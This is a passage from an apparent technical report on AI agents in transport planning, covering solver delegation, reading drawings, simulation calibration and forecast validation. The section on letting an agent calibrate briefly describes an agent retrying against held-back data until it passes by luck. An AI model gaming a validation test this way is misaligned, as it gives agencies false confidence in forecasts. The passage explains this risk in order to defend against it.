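time taken + (average time of an action / number of times operators took it in that situation)

Suppose the average action takes 10 minutes. An 8-minute action that operators took 50 times gets a score of 8.2, while a 6-minute action that they took only twice gets 11. The optimiser selects the lower score, so it chooses the slower but more familiar action.

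Both systems generally matched the manual well on 300 test incidents but did worse on breakdowns. The manual prescribes several steps for a breakdown, but in practice some drivers restart the car and leave, so the systems often advised doing nothing. Cercola and colleagues then changed incident details that should not have affected the response. The system with the optimiser was more consistent, so they recommend it.

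Consistency matters when two operators on the same shift describe the same crash differently, but a system can be consistent and still make the same mistake every time. This optimiser learns from what operators did, not from the manual, so if they habitually skipped a step, it would learn to skip it too. It also depends on the language model to translate the crash description accurately. If the translation leaves out that someone is injured, the optimiser will choose a response suited to a less serious crash.

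### Delegating the search as well as the sum

Choosing where to widen roads is harder, because drivers respond by switching routes until nobody can gain by switching again, a state called equilibrium. In October 2026, Lee, Kim and Sohn tested how much of this work to take away from the language model in *Large Language Model Assisted Transportation Planning through a Differentiable User Equilibrium Layer*.

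Some agents received only the data and could write their own code. Others also had a solver that finds the equilibrium. A third group had the solver and its gradient, which shows how a small change to each setting would affect the result, for all settings at once. All worked on a standard test network of 76 road links based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota.

One task was to calibrate the formula for travel time on each link against traffic counts. The formula is

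time = empty-road time × (1 + α × (flow / capacity)^β)

With the usual values of 0.15 for α and 4 for β, a link at capacity takes 15 percent longer than an empty one. The agents had to find both numbers for all 76 links from counts on 58 of them. The other task was to choose which links to widen, with the aim of minimising the combined cost of travel time and construction. Here are the results for the version of that task in which drivers had many alternative routes:

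| Model | Error in traffic: own code / solver / solver and gradient | Total cost in $ million: own code / solver / solver and gradient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Luna | 631.4 / 677.9 / 7.96 | 1,873.9 / 716.9 / 622.9 |
| Claude Sonnet | 323.6 / 332.8 / 7.96 | 622.3 / 622.1 / 622.0 |
| GPT-Sol | 267.2 / 280.5 / 7.96 | 696.8 / 624.4 / 622.5 |
| Claude Opus | 36.5 / 32.5 / 7.96 | 625.3 / 621.9 / 620.5 |

The solver by itself hardly helped with the first task. It calculated the traffic correctly for any settings an agent tried, but the agent still had to decide which of 152 numbers to change next. With Claude Sonnet and the solver, the error varied by 53.7 percent of its average across five runs. With the gradient, the error was 7.96 in every run, whichever model was used. This repeatability may matter as much as accuracy to a public agency, which may have to defend the result at a hearing.

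In the widening task, the solver alone kept the weakest model from producing a terrible design, and adding the gradient improved the design further. Stronger models needed less help. When drivers had fewer alternative routes, every agent's design cost between $371 million and $376.4 million. Lee and colleagues also recalculated the cost of every design with the same solver, so no agent could gain from an error in its own code. Agencies could use the same check.

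The agents could match the traffic counts closely without recovering the true formulas. With the gradient, Claude Sonnet's traffic was off by an average of 0.06 percent, but its values of α were off by 70 percent, because many combinations of values fit the same counts. The test's artificial conditions also favoured a solver, since the counts came from a simulation and contained no errors. The researchers also supplied the network, the budget and the goal, and an agent that misread the budget would have optimised the wrong problem with the same precision.

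### What delegation removes and what it leaves

The table sorts the errors by whether handing the calculation to a tested program removes them, and adds a further safeguard for each.

| Error | Does delegation remove it? | Further safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or a misread coefficient | Yes, if the code is right | Rerun the manual's worked examples after every update |
| A different answer on every run | Largely, if the program also does the search | Repeat the task and compare |
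| A value outside the method's range | Only where someone has written a rule | An engineer decides whether the method still applies |
| A plausible but wrong value, such as 1,500 for 1,800 | No | Trace each input to its source |
| The wrong procedure or edition | No | Confirm the road type and edition before the run |
| A value made up to fill a form | No, and a strict form can cause it | Accept "unknown" as an answer |
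| A result altered in the report | No | Compare the report with the tool's output by program |

The inputs to an HCM study are usually manageable to trace. The four-lane highway needs about ten, including the hourly volume, the volume in the busiest 15 minutes and the share of trucks. If the agent lists each input with its unit and source, a reviewer can check the list against the count sheet in a few minutes without redoing any arithmetic. If the agent also has to list the road type, a wrong one is easy to spot.

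Delegating calculations to a shared library can also spread errors. A wrong coefficient would affect every agency that uses the library, not just one office, as it would in an engineer's own spreadsheet, and comparing results between agencies would not reveal it. CrossTraffic's code is open, so outside engineers can inspect the coefficients, but an agency should still rework a few of its own past studies by an independent method before relying on any library.

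## Reading drawings, images and point clouds

Most inputs to a Highway Capacity Manual study are already numbers in a table, so a reviewer can trace them quickly. A simulation also needs the length of each turn bay, the number of lanes at each stop line and the turns each lane allows, and an agency may have this information only on drawings or in photographs. An agent reading these can misread a value and produce a plausible number that a range check will accept.

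### How a model receives a drawing or a scan

Transport analysts use four main kinds of visual input. Plan sheets are engineering drawings of a road or junction, with dimensions and notes. Maps and satellite images show how streets connect and where the lanes are. Camera images show signs, arrows and parked cars from street level. Point clouds come from laser scanners, which record the positions of millions of points on the surfaces around them. Engineers use point clouds to measure the clearance under a bridge or to make an inventory of signs and poles.

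A plan sheet usually begins as a computer-aided design (CAD) file. Every line in the file belongs to a named layer, such as kerbs or dimensions, and each dimension records the two points it measures between. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *CivilCADBench* that printing discards this structure. The layers disappear, and a dimension becomes a few lines with a number beside them.

The AI service then resizes the picture of the page and converts it into tokens, which can lose more detail. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, gets about 1,024 tokens per image. On an A3 sheet, each token covers a square about 11 mm across, large enough to hold several dimension labels. When Zheng and colleagues sent this model the four quarters of each page as well as the whole page, its accuracy on single-page questions rose from 50.8 to 60.4 percent.

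An agent can receive a map as data, like the OpenStreetMap files that SUMO converts, or as a picture. Most language models can't take in raw point clouds, so these have to be converted first. Gong, Shi and colleagues (2026) used software to draw each point cloud as two flat pictures for *TRIP-Evaluate*, their test of transport knowledge. One shows an 80 by 80 metre area from above, at 10 cm per pixel, and the other shows the view from a virtual camera 1.5 metres above the ground. A model could hardly detect from these pictures that a bridge is 5 cm too low, though a program might be able to measure the bridge's height from the original points.

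### A turn bay on the wrong approach

Suppose an agent builds a simulation of a junction from a scanned plan sheet. The sheet shows two left-turn bays, the short extra lanes where drivers wait to turn. The northbound bay is 30 metres long and the eastbound one is 90 metres. Their labels sit close together at the corner of the junction, and the agent swaps them.

On the real street, each left-turn signal is red for 100 seconds of every two-minute cycle. If 180 northbound drivers an hour turn left, five arrive during each red. The northbound bay holds four cars at about 7.5 metres each, so the fifth blocks the lane for through traffic. In the simulation, that bay is 90 metres long and the queue never fills it. Eastbound, 240 drivers an hour turn left and the queue reaches about 50 metres, which fits in the real eastbound bay but overflows the simulated one.

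SUMO runs normally, because both lengths are plausible. The results show long delays eastbound and little trouble northbound, so the agent recommends extending the eastbound bay to 60 metres. A designer who starts work on the extension will probably catch the eastbound error, because the bay is already 90 metres long. The northbound error may go unnoticed, because nobody has a reason to recheck the drawing for an approach that seems to work well. If the agent had given both approaches 90 metres, it would have recommended no changes, and northbound drivers would have stayed stuck behind the fifth car.

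The agent read both numbers correctly, so a sharper scan might not have helped. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), a test of reading large engineering drawings, sorts errors by the ability that failed. The table applies this scheme to the turn bay and gives each ability's share of the errors classified in the paper.

| Ability | How it could fail for the northbound bay | Share of errors classified by Li and colleagues |
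|---|---|---|
| Seeing a detail | The model reads 30 as 80 | 12.1% |
| Linking it to the right object | The model assigns the eastbound length to the northbound bay | 17.2% |
| Reconstructing relations | The model connects the bay to the wrong lane, or misses that it continues on the next sheet | 47.3% |
| Drawing an engineering conclusion | The model has the right length but miscalculates how many cars fit | 23.4% |

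Only about an eighth of the errors came from misreading what was on the page. An agency that tests an agent only by asking it to read out labels would therefore miss most of its errors.

### Scores on engineering drawings

Li and colleagues collected 107 complete drawings from mechanical engineering, architecture and transport, and 377 questions about them. Transport accounts for 41 of the drawings and 128 of the questions. Each model received the whole sheet, had no tools, and wrote free-form answers. An answer counted as correct only if every essential part was right. Three language models marked the answers against a reference, and a human reviewer agreed with their majority verdict on 86 of 90 sampled answers.

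On the transport drawings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3 percent, Qwen3.8-Max 46.1, GPT-5.6 Luna 44.3, GPT-5.5 39.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 31.8. The other six models scored between 15 and 28 percent. The order of the top three is uncertain, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score typically varied by about four points between runs and Luna's by nearly seven. Results from another field are a poor guide to performance on transport drawings, since Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57.5 percent on mechanical drawings, almost as high as the leader.

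Giving the models a closer look helped considerably. Li and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-5.4, which was not in the main test. The table averages accuracy over the four models and the three fields:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole sheet | 36.4% |
| The sheet and four fixed, overlapping crops | 49.3% |
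| The sheet and a rereading of one or two regions that the model had located | 41.4% |
| A search for several relevant regions, then a rereading of up to two | 49.7% |

The fixed crops did best on transport drawings and normally need one request, compared with three for either kind of rereading. Locating a region and rereading it lowered accuracy on mechanical drawings from 44.1 to 36.5 percent, likely because a model that picks the wrong region then examines the wrong part of the drawing closely. Even with the better methods, the models got about half of the questions wrong.

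Newer models do far better, at least on clean drawings. Zheng and colleagues asked seven models 2,183 questions about drawings of bridges, roads and other civil works. Each question has six options, up to four of them correct, and the model must pick all the correct ones and no others. A random guess has a 1 in 56 chance of being right. Each wrong option is the answer a model would reach by tying a value to the wrong object or reference point, so the questions directly test for the turn-bay mistake. Some questions came with one page, some with a few relevant pages and two similar-looking ones, and some with about 30 pages to search.

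| Model | One page | A few pages | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 75.5% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60.4% | 63.8% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.2% | 61.4% | 53.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 57.4% | 60.2% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.3% | 43.1% | 8.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the October test, scores about 20 points lower than its successors on the newer test, so the 50 percent score on transport drawings is probably out of date. GPT-6 Astra would not necessarily score over 90 percent on those drawings, because GPT-5.6 Sol also scored lower on them than on the newer test. The newer test also used clean prints, while many agencies' records are scans with handwritten changes.

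A simulation also needs many values to be right at once. On Zheng and colleagues' short questions about single facts, GPT-6 Astra answered 94 to 96 percent correctly. If an agent read 20 values from a plan set with that accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would get all 20 right only 28 to 41 percent of the time.

The strongest models can also read every fact correctly and still combine them wrongly. One question asked how many trees stand on certain segments of a road's central reservation, which runs across two sheets. The first sheet shows three groups of four trees and the second shows four such groups, but one group appears on both, so the correct answer is 24. When GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol searched the whole set, they opened all the relevant pages and correctly answered a separate question about which group appears twice. They still counted that group twice and answered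 28. Both gave the right answer when given the relevant pages directly.

Changing a drawing is much harder than reading one. In another task, the models received a CAD drawing and a new parameter, such as a wider slab, and had to produce the revised sheet. GPT-6 Astra wrote 48 percent of the changed values correctly and GPT-6.1 Sol 49 percent. In one case, GPT-6 Astra recalculated the length of a reinforcing bar as 7,902 mm instead of 8,712 mm, which also made the totals wrong. Both models would have scored higher overall by returning the original sheet unchanged. An agent that reads the existing turn bays well may therefore still do badly at drawing the longer one it recommends.

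### Photographs and satellite images

In a May 2026 study, Gong and colleagues wrote 837 four-choice questions covering traffic management, travel, vehicles, and planning and design. Of these, 596 are text only, 198 include an image and 43 include two pictures of a point cloud. A preview version of Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall score, 88.8 percent. Most of the other models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 75 and 85 percent. The study tested each model in a single run.

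Most models scored lower on image questions than on text questions, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.4 points higher and Qwen2-VL-72B scored 2.9 points higher. Gong and colleagues suggest that an image can settle a question by showing a lane marking, or confuse the model with glare, blur or objects in the way. However, the image and text questions are different, so some of the gap may come from one set being harder than the other.

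In *PAVE*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a task closer to building a simulation. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol for the lane layout of 44 approaches to signalised junctions in Tempe, Arizona. A layout counted as correct only if the model listed every lane in order, with the turns allowed from each. From one satellite image per junction, Claude got 54.5 percent right and GPT 63.6 percent. Putting street-level photographs on the same sheet as the satellite image lowered the scores to 50.0 and 49.2 percent.

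Adding pictures can make the model less accurate because it has to recognise the same lane in each one. Left and right are reversed in a photograph taken facing approaching traffic. The same strip of road may be parking in one picture and a turn lane at the stop line in another. Adding photographs also left fewer pixels for each view, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the photographs themselves.

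In the researchers' own system, the model marks the lane edges on one approach, ordinary code measures them and draws them on the other pictures, and the model then decides which turns each numbered lane allows. This raised the scores to 90.9 percent for Claude and 85.6 percent for GPT, but took 18 or 19 requests per junction instead of one. The system still doesn't measure the length of turn lanes, so it would not have prevented the swapped bays.

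The earlier *RoadBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 3,040 questions about road markings in five Chinese cities. On some tasks, the models did worse than simple rules or random choice. The Tempe results suggest that models have improved since then, but that a single request is still a poor way to use them.

*CivilBench* (Yuan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) covers damage and disasters instead of road layouts. It tested 17 models on 972 questions, some about photographs of cracked or collapsed structures and some about tables of disaster records. It excluded photo questions that a model could answer without the photo. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 71.1 percent overall but only 60.5 percent on questions about the type, extent and location of damage. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

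The models were much weaker at comparing records than their overall score suggests. In one task, they saw four labelled examples and then had to decide which of two cases was more severe. They averaged 50.9 percent, about the same as guessing. In another, they had to name both the highest and the lowest of three cases. They averaged 23.8 percent, compared with about 17 percent for guessing, and the best model reached only 37.8 percent.

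Extra information helped GPT-5 mini with this ranking task, but not reliably. Hints about the relevant formulas raised its score from 26.7 to 35.6 percent, and adding a web search raised it to 46.7 percent. The search corrected 20 wrong answers but also made 10 correct answers wrong. An agent that looks up a turn-bay length online could likewise replace a correct reading with one from another junction.

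### Point clouds and calculations

In tests by Gong and colleagues, every model scored much lower on point clouds than on text, by 29.7 to 57.5 percentage points. There were only 43 point-cloud questions, so a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and the exact drops are unreliable. Still, drops this large across every model are hard to explain by chance. They barely affect the overall score, because a model that got every point-cloud question wrong could still score 94.9 percent on the whole test.

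These questions measure how well models understand two flat pictures of a point cloud, but some researchers give the model more of the geometry. *Inter-3D VQA* (2026) combines roadside camera images with laser data, and found that the laser data helped especially with questions about positions and numbers. All its data came from one junction, so the result may not hold at others. *WHU-Infra3D* (2026) pairs street images with laser scans along 53.8 km of city streets, for inventories of roadside equipment. The methods it tested can perform worse in a different city, so an agency would need to test such a system on its own streets.

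Calculation was also weak in the transport test. Gong and colleagues report 45.6 percent accuracy on numerical questions in text form, and about 42 percent on hard ones. The best models must have done better. Even if Gemini 3 Flash had answered every other question correctly, it would have needed to get at least 63 percent of the 255 numerical questions right to reach its overall score. The models also had to reply with a single letter, whereas an agent can hand the arithmetic to a program, although the result will still be wrong if the program is given data for the eastbound bay by mistake.

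### Remedies for a misread value

An agency has four main ways to catch errors in values that an agent extracts from a drawing or image. The table compares them on four mistakes.

| Remedy | 30 metres read as 80 | Two bay lengths swapped | One object counted twice across two sheets | Drawing out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program reads the original CAD or GIS file | Avoids it | Avoids it, if the file has coordinates | Avoids it, if the file holds the object once | Misses it |
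| A second reading by a model | Often catches it | May repeat it | May repeat it | Misses it |
| A check against a known total | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it, unless the total is newer |
| A person compares each value with the drawing | Catches it | Catches it, if the approach is in view | May miss it | Misses it without a site visit or recent photo |

The original file is the best source when the agency has it. A program can read the coordinates of the turn bay's two ends from the file and work out which approach the bay is on, so nobody has to interpret a label. *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (2026) recommends this division of work for building plans. Code supplies the coordinates, because a model can only estimate them from a picture, and the model interprets symbols that the code can't.

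Having the model read the CAD file instead of the print helps much less. Zheng and colleagues compared the two on 122 questions, and GPT-6 Astra answered 95.9 percent correctly from the print and 96.7 percent from the CAD file. The main obstacle to using CAD files is that agencies and contractors often have only the print. A CAD file may also show what the designer intended rather than what the contractor built.

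GIS (geographic information system) files, which store map features with their coordinates, can be incomplete too. In Tempe, OpenStreetMap had lane tags for 29 of the 44 approaches, and only 13 of those had the right layout. An agent that relied on the map would have done worse than one that used the satellite image.

A second reading by the same model catches few of its errors. In Tempe, the model counted the lanes again from unmarked pictures without seeing its first answer. Claude Opus 5.5 got an average of 7.3 lane counts wrong on its first pass through the 44 approaches. The second reading caught 1.3 of these. Lane widths measured by code, together with the model's own notes of low confidence, caught another 3.7, and the remaining 2.3 went unnoticed. GPT-6.1 Sol started with 9.7 errors, of which 2.7 went unnoticed.

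In all three runs, Claude first classified a lane shared by cars and a streetcar as rail only, though a later step corrected the error in one run. Repeating the same question would have made the error look more certain. For the turn bays, it would be better to ask a different question, such as how far the northbound bay extends from the stop line, measured against the drawing's scale.

Checking against a known total works well for finding omissions and double counting. Comparing the answer of 28 trees with a planting schedule that listed 24 would have revealed the error. But the two bays add up to 120 metres in either order, so checking the total can't reveal the swap. Liu and colleagues point out that traffic counts have a similar limit. If observers counted left turns on an approach where the model's layout has no left-turn lane, the layout must be wrong. But a missing or surplus lane affects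 the simulated flow only when traffic is close to capacity. They have not yet tried using traffic counts to check layouts.

A reviewer can catch all of these reading errors if the agent shows them the right part of the drawing. A reviewer given only a list with the entry "northbound bay, 90 metres" can find a 90 on the sheet and tick it off without checking that it belongs to that bay. The agent should instead show the part of the drawing it used, with the label, the bay and the name of the approach all visible. Checking a junction with four approaches and six values for each would take perhaps ten minutes this way.

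The agency can't save much of that time by checking only the values the system marks as doubtful. Over three runs in Tempe, the system marked 20 of Claude's layouts, which included only 6 of its 12 errors. It marked 13 of GPT's layouts, which included 3 of its 19 errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that a person still has to look at every approach.

If a plan set has hundreds of values, the agent can rerun the simulation with plausible alternatives to help decide which values need the closest check. Swapping the lengths of the two bays would reverse the recommendation, so an engineer should confirm both against the drawing before anyone acts on the study. A lane width needs only a quick look if changing it by 10 cm leaves the result the same.

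## When a correct run still gives a wrong forecast

Reviewers can catch an input error, such as a swapped turn bay, by checking the drawing, but a forecast can also be wrong when every input matches its source and the software followed the method exactly. A calculation is correct if the program did what the method prescribes with the inputs it received. It is valid if the model also represents the place and the question well enough for the decision. A simulation that fixes every driver's route may be valid for comparing two signal plans on one street, but not for predicting the effects of closing that street, because drivers would take another road.

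An agent's log can show that a run was correct, but evidence that the model is valid has to come from real-world observations, usually traffic counts. A model can also match those counts for the wrong reasons.

### Matching counts with the wrong trips

Engineers usually use the GEH statistic to judge how closely modelled traffic matches counts. A model that predicts 1,100 vehicles an hour where 1,000 were counted scores about 3.1, just over the Texas limit for state roads. Such limits apply only to hourly flows. The same 10 percent error scores 1.5 on fifteen-minute counts (275 against 250) and 9.8 on daily counts (11,000 against 10,000), so an agent that does not convert the counts to hourly flows could pass a bad model or reject a good one.

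Even a perfect GEH of zero doesn't establish that the model has the right trips. Suppose a northern and a southern suburb each send out 100 drivers an hour, and a factory and a hospital each receive 100. Two opposite origin-destination tables fit those counts:

| Trips per hour | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| North to factory | 100 | 0 |
| North to hospital | 0 | 100 |
| South to factory | 0 | 100 |
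| South to hospital | 100 | 0 |

The city is considering a new road that would cut six minutes from trips between the northern suburb and the factory but shorten no other trips. Under pattern A, the road would save drivers a combined ten hours of travel in every such hour. Under pattern B, it would save nothing. Any mixture of the two patterns also fits the counts.

The four counts supply only three independent facts about the four unknown flows, because departures and arrivals have the same total and the fourth count therefore follows from the other three. The shortfall grows with the number of zones. With 100 zones, the table has 10,000 cells and the zone counts supply only 199 independent facts. Counts on streets between the zones narrow the choice, but seldom to a single table.

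### What automatic calibration leaves out

An analyst also has to set how the simulated drivers behave. Setting up one freeway simulation, from data collection to calibration, typically takes 180 to 4,500 working hours, according to a 2014 estimate cited in *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (Hickert, Samaei and colleagues, working paper, August 2026). Researchers have therefore written algorithms that search for good settings automatically. The paper argues that most of this automation is an illusion, because researchers still choose by hand which settings the algorithm may change, how far, and from what starting point. They rarely document these choices or test a new method against earlier ones. Only one study in the paper's review compared its method with more than one predecessor.

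To separate the algorithms from the handwork, Hickert and colleagues built an open benchmark in SUMO with three highway networks. The smallest is a 1.3 km road with an on-ramp, eight minutes of traffic and 400 vehicles, and its "observations" come from another simulation, so the researchers know the true traffic exactly. The other two represent a three-mile, one-way stretch and a four-mile, two-way stretch of Interstate 24 in Tennessee. These are the average errors on the small network:

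| Method | Error in detector counts | Error in speeds |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO's default driver settings | 5.06 | 39.8% |
| Bayesian fit of car-following behaviour | 5.93 | 32.9% |
| Genetic algorithm (recombines the best settings from each round) | 4.40 | 9.6% |
| SPSA (changes all settings slightly at random and follows the improvement) | 3.59 | 18.1% |
| Simulation-in-the-loop search, designed for sensor data such as flow and speed | 3.71 | 5.2% |

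SPSA and the simulation-in-the-loop search match the counts about equally well, given how much the scores vary between runs, but SPSA's speeds are more than three times as far off. An agency that checked only the counts would have had no reason to prefer either method. If it had chosen SPSA, its delay estimates could have been badly wrong, because delay depends on speed.

Researchers usually leave some settings, such as the simulation's time step, out of calibration, but changing one of them by 10 percent could more than double the error in speeds. Two analysts who use the same method with different values for these settings could therefore get very different results without either making a mistake. Adding 5 percent random error to the detector data also quickly degraded the result, even on the small network.

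On the large network, none of the methods adequately reproduced stop-and-go waves, the bands of braking that travel backwards through dense traffic. In some runs the waves disappeared. The speed maps show this failure clearly, and it matters for any study of congestion, but how far the methods fell short on the larger networks is uncertain because the paper so far gives numerical scores only for the small one.

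Automatic calibration can still be useful despite these results. On the small network, the best method cut the speed error from 40 to 5 percent, and methods that adjusted more kinds of settings generally did better. But according to the paper, published methods are incomplete, so nobody can tell how much of a good result came from the algorithm.

### Letting an agent calibrate

An agent can run the search and make the choices that researchers used to make by hand. It can also try hundreds of combinations overnight, which makes it more likely to find one that fits for the wrong reason. In the Sioux Falls test described earlier, an agent matched traffic to within 0.06 percent even though its values for one setting were off by 70 percent.

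A lane closure shows how this can spoil a forecast. The number of vehicles a lane can carry in an hour is roughly

capacity = 3,600 / (time gap + 7.5 / speed)

where the time gap is how many seconds drivers leave to the car ahead, 7.5 metres is the length of a car plus the space in front of it when stopped, and speed is in metres per second. At 25 metres per second, a gap of 1.5 seconds gives 2,000 vehicles an hour and a gap of 1.2 seconds gives 2,400.

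Suppose two lanes together carry 2,300 vehicles an hour on ordinary days. The true gap between vehicles is 1.5 seconds, but a simulation with a shorter gap also reproduces the traffic counts, because the road has ample spare capacity either way. The counts therefore give an agent no reason to choose the true value. The city then asks what would happen if it closed one lane for two hours. With the true gap, the simulated queue grows by 300 vehicles an hour and reaches 600 vehicles by the end of the closure, while with the shorter gap no queue forms.

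Hickert and colleagues point out that if a simulated road has too little congestion, the analyst may not know whether to add vehicles or make the drivers more cautious. An agent told to reduce the error will make whichever change does so, and its report may record only the final GEH scores.

Data held back for validation can expose such a model, but only if they contain information that the calibration data didn't. In the example with two suburbs, both patterns would pass a test against a held-back hospital count, because the other three counts already determine it. A survey that matches number plates between the northern suburb and the factory would show which pattern is right. For the lane closure, the city needs speeds or queue lengths from a day when a crash or roadworks blocked a lane.

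Validation results also depend on the day chosen. In the Interstate 24 tests, the genetic algorithm reproduced traffic reasonably well on a day with steady congestion but failed on a day with stop-and-go waves. An agency that validated only on the steady day would have accepted the model.

The agent also mustn't be able to use the held-back data to improve its score. If a bad model has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, an agent that keeps recalibrating and retrying has a 65 percent chance of getting a false pass within ten independent tries. It's safest to store the data where the agent can't read them and have a separate program score the final model once. If the model fails, the next attempt needs fresh data.

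One advantage of agents is that a program can record every setting an agent tried, the ranges it searched and the settings it left alone, whereas analysts usually record little of their trial and error over several weeks. The agency could then rerun its forecast with several calibrations that fit the counts equally well. If one predicts no queue and another a queue of 600 vehicles, the agency can honestly report only that the counts aren't enough to tell which is right.

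### How accurate human forecasts have been

Traffic on the Indian Street Bridge in Palm City, Florida, was 60 percent below the forecast, although the model had matched base-year traffic reasonably well. The case comes from NCHRP Report 934, published by the National Academies in 2020, which compared forecasts with later counts on about 1,300 road projects. The report is the best baseline for judging an agent because it shows how far off professional forecasts usually are.

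On average, traffic was about 6 percent below the forecast. The typical miss, ignoring its direction, was 17 percent, and for 90 percent of projects, traffic was between 38 percent below and 37 percent above the forecast. For a road with a forecast of 20,000 vehicles a day, that range is 12,400 to 27,400. Forecasts from regional travel models missed by 16.9 percent on average, compared with 22.2 percent for forecasts that extended past counts. Misses also varied by agency, from 13.7 percent at the most accurate to 32 percent at the least accurate.

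The researchers examined several projects closely and recalculated the forecasts using the actual population, employment, fuel prices and other inputs. The table shows how far traffic was from the forecast before and after these corrections.

| Project | Original forecast | With corrected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Indian Street Bridge, Florida | −60% | −56% |
| Eastown Road Extension, Ohio | −43% | −28% |
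| Cynthiana Bypass, Kentucky | −27% | −8% |
| Central Artery Tunnel, Boston (new links) | −16% | −10% |
| US-41, Wisconsin | −5% | −6% |

The report concludes that correcting the inputs removed most of the error in four of the five cases, but these figures support that conclusion only for Cynthiana, where traffic entering from outside the modelled area was 43 percent below what the forecasters assumed. An agent given the same assumption would have made the same mistake, however well it ran the model. The researchers could not explain the gap for the Florida bridge.

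Some forecast errors come from events that no model or agent can foresee, such as a recession. Each additional percentage point of unemployment in the opening year is associated with about 3 percent less traffic. If two roads have the same forecast but one opens with unemployment at 4.5 percent and the other at 9.5 percent, the second should have about 15 percent less traffic. With little extra time, an agent can run the forecast under several economic assumptions and report a range.

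A 17 percent error may also matter less than it seems. In 95 percent of the cases reviewed, the error was too small to change the number of lanes needed. In 4 percent, fewer lanes would have been enough, and in 1 percent the road needed more. However, the sample was not random, and recent records include many routine jobs, such as repaving, for which the forecast hardly affects the design. The 95 percent share would probably be lower for new bypasses.

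An agency comparing an agent with this record has to compare forecasts for similar roads. On individual road segments, the typical error was 25 percent overall but 12.4 percent where the forecast was at least 60,000 vehicles a day. An agent tested only on busy freeways could therefore show about half the overall error without being more accurate than past forecasts for similar roads.

With forecasts as scattered as these, an agency would also need about 80 completed projects to measure an agent's average bias to within 5 percentage points, and waiting for them to open would take years. The agency could instead give the agent only the data available before an existing road was built, then compare its forecast with what happened. The road should have opened after the cutoff date of the language model's training data, which may otherwise include the result.

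### Language models as travellers

Travel demand models are built on household surveys, in which people keep a diary of where they went in a day, when, why and how. Some researchers now ask language models to write these diaries, or to choose between the car and the bus as a particular person would. Earlier tests of simulated residents covered opinions and votes. Travel is easier to check because surveys and counts record what people do.

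For *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models* (2025), Golrokh Amin, Rhoads and colleagues used census and land-use data to create 2,143 imaginary residents of Connecticut, one for each small census area. They asked Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, to write a weekday diary for each resident. For Llama 3, they used the state's travel survey only to score the diaries, not to train the model. For comparison, they fitted standard statistical models to the survey and used them to generate diaries for the same residents.

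The score compares each diary with real people who are similar in traits such as age, employment and income. It averages four parts: the number of trips, their purposes, the time between them and the means of travel. Llama 3 averaged 0.692 out of 1 and the statistical models 0.628. Llama 3 did better on trip purposes, while the statistical models did better on the number of trips and the time between them. When the researchers pooled all the diaries and compared them with the whole survey, Llama 3 again scored higher, with 0.779 against 0.706.

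Part of the individual score favours average diaries. If half of a group makes two trips a day and half makes six, a diary with four trips gets full marks for its trip count, although nobody in the group makes four, and every real diary gets half marks. Llama 3's scores varied less than those of the statistical models. Golrokh Amin and colleagues present this as a strength, but it could also mean that Llama 3's travellers are too alike.

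The diaries were also very stable, averaging between 3.18 and 3.23 trips per person across seven complete runs. But the survey average is 3.72, so the model's residents make about 14 percent fewer trips. In a town of 50,000 people, that would leave out roughly 26,000 trips a day. Repeating the run would never reveal this gap, some of which may come from how the researchers sampled the imaginary residents.

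In three sample diaries chosen to illustrate coherent output, all nine trips take between 45 and 55 minutes, while the average trip in the survey takes about 16. One resident takes 50 minutes to drive 3.1 miles for errands, which is walking pace. The score doesn't measure speed or trip length, so it can't detect this error. Three diaries are too few to establish how common the problem is, but a simulation that used such times would keep cars on the road about three times as long as it should.

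Calibration can correct some of these errors. *CALM* (Cheng, 2026) combines a language model with a conventional model of how people choose between seven means of travel, including the subway and the bicycle. Using data on 110,691 trips from New York City's 2024 mobility survey, Cheng fitted the choice model to 2,382 people and tested it on 986 others. Calibration reduced the error in the simulated shares of each means of travel from 0.156 to 0.004, where 0 means they match the real shares exactly.

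Adding the language model made the shares for each means of travel less accurate. In a matched test with 75 simulated travellers over four days, the calibrated choice model alone had an error of 0.001, while the three versions that used GPT-4o mini, also a 2024 model, had errors of 0.036 to 0.045. Travellers in those three versions switched between means of travel less often, but the study doesn't report how often real New Yorkers switch, so it can't show whether this is more realistic. The language model made trip times slightly more accurate, but the average error was still larger than the range covering the middle half of real trip times in every version, including the one that matched the shares almost exactly.

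Testing a model on people whose data were not used to fit it is good practice, but it doesn't show whether the model can predict the effect of a new policy. Models of this kind add a constant for each means of travel and adjust it until the predicted shares match the observed ones. Suppose 30 percent of commuters take the bus. With different constants, two models can both reproduce that share exactly, even if one gives travel time a weight of 0.05 per minute and the other only 0.02. If the city then makes the bus ten minutes faster, the first model predicts a bus share of 41 percent and the second 34 percent. Data from new respondents in the same year would not show which model is right, unless they also show how people react to different travel times.

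Cheng tested how the simulation responds to rain, delays, and higher fares and parking prices, but only by checking that fewer people chose the affected option as conditions worsened. When a simple rule-based planner replaced the language model, the share of trips on foot fell from 54 percent to zero in moderate rain. This result passes the check even though many New Yorkers walk in the rain.

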